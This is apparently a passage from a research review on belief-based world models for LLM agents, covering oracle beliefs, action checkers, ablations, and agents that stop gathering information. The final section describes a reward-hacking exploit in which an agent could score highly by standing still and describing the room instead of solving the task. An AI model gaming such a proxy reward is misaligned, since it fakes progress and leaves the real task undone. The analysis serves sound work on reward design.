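An accurate belief helps only if the language model uses it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) tested this separately from learning a belief, by giving models a belief that was correct by construction. A program tracked the state of the game, and the agent could ask it questions such as where an object might be. In ALFWorld, the program started with an equal probability for every place where the game could put the object. When the agent found one of these places empty, the program set that place's probability to zero and rescaled the rest.

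The agents used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B or Claude Sonnet 4.6 without further training. The researchers also tested a checker that warns an agent when a planned action is impossible. Combining the belief and the checker helped every agent on all three benchmarks and generally worked better than using either alone. The gains were smallest where the model already did well. Sonnet nearly solved ALFWorld and ScienceWorld by itself, and the belief only made it slightly faster. On BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has a limited field of view, the belief helped Sonnet substantially and the checker made little difference.

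Part of the benefit could have come from better memory, so Kumar and colleagues tested a version that remembered everything the agent had observed but, when asked about an undiscovered object, answered only that the agent had not seen it yet. This version helped in some settings, but the full belief did consistently better.

They also tested whether the probabilities matter or only the list of possible places. In a modified ALFWorld, objects appeared in a few places much more often than in others. Agents that received the places in random order without probabilities eventually succeeded about as often as agents that received the probabilities, but they took longer. With ten possible places and their distribution, searching the most likely places first takes 2.9 attempts on average, while searching in random order takes 5.5. An agent trained only to name the most probable place would not know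 where to look next if the object wasn't there.

These results show how much a very good belief can help, but a learned belief may help less. Even at execution, the program had privileged information about which places the game could choose for each object and, in the modified game, how often the game chose each place. In one task, Sonnet had to find and heat an egg, which the game had hidden in the garbage can. Without the belief, Sonnet used up its steps searching cupboards and drawers, including places where the game never puts eggs. With the belief, it worked through a short list that included the garbage can. A belief loss could teach an agent the same frequencies over many training episodes, but they would be wrong in a real kitchen, where eggs are rarely in the garbage.

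### Agents that stop gathering information

An agent with a good belief still has to choose to look for what it doesn't know. Agents trained on reward can stop looking, a failure that researchers named information self-locking in 2026. In the Sphinx task, for example, only Believer learned to ask when the penalty for asking was high.

Kumar and colleagues use a car changing lanes to show what a belief adds to simulation. The car may simulate only futures in which its blind spot is empty, and so go ahead. A belief about the blind spot would include the car's uncertainty about what is there, giving it a reason to check first.

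State supervision can teach an agent to use information without teaching it to seek it. In Agent-BRACE, the belief rewards train only the belief model, so the policy learns to look around only if doing so helps it win. The policies in PABU and LAMB copy labelled actions, so they will search about as often as searching appears in the labels. VAGEN's agent writes its beliefs and chooses its actions with the same model, so a reward for accurate beliefs can also reinforce the actions that made them accurate.

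However, that reward can encourage the wrong actions. VAGEN's agents can earn up to 1 per turn for accurate text and lose 0.1 for each step without success. In a three-turn game, an agent still does much better by solving the task, which earns 10. In a 100-turn game with the same rewards, an agent could earn about 90 by standing still and describing the room. Designers could avoid this by rewarding how much the belief improves at each step instead of how accurate it is. In the tiger game, if they measured improvement by the fall in log loss, the agent could earn at most 0.69 in total, however long it listened.
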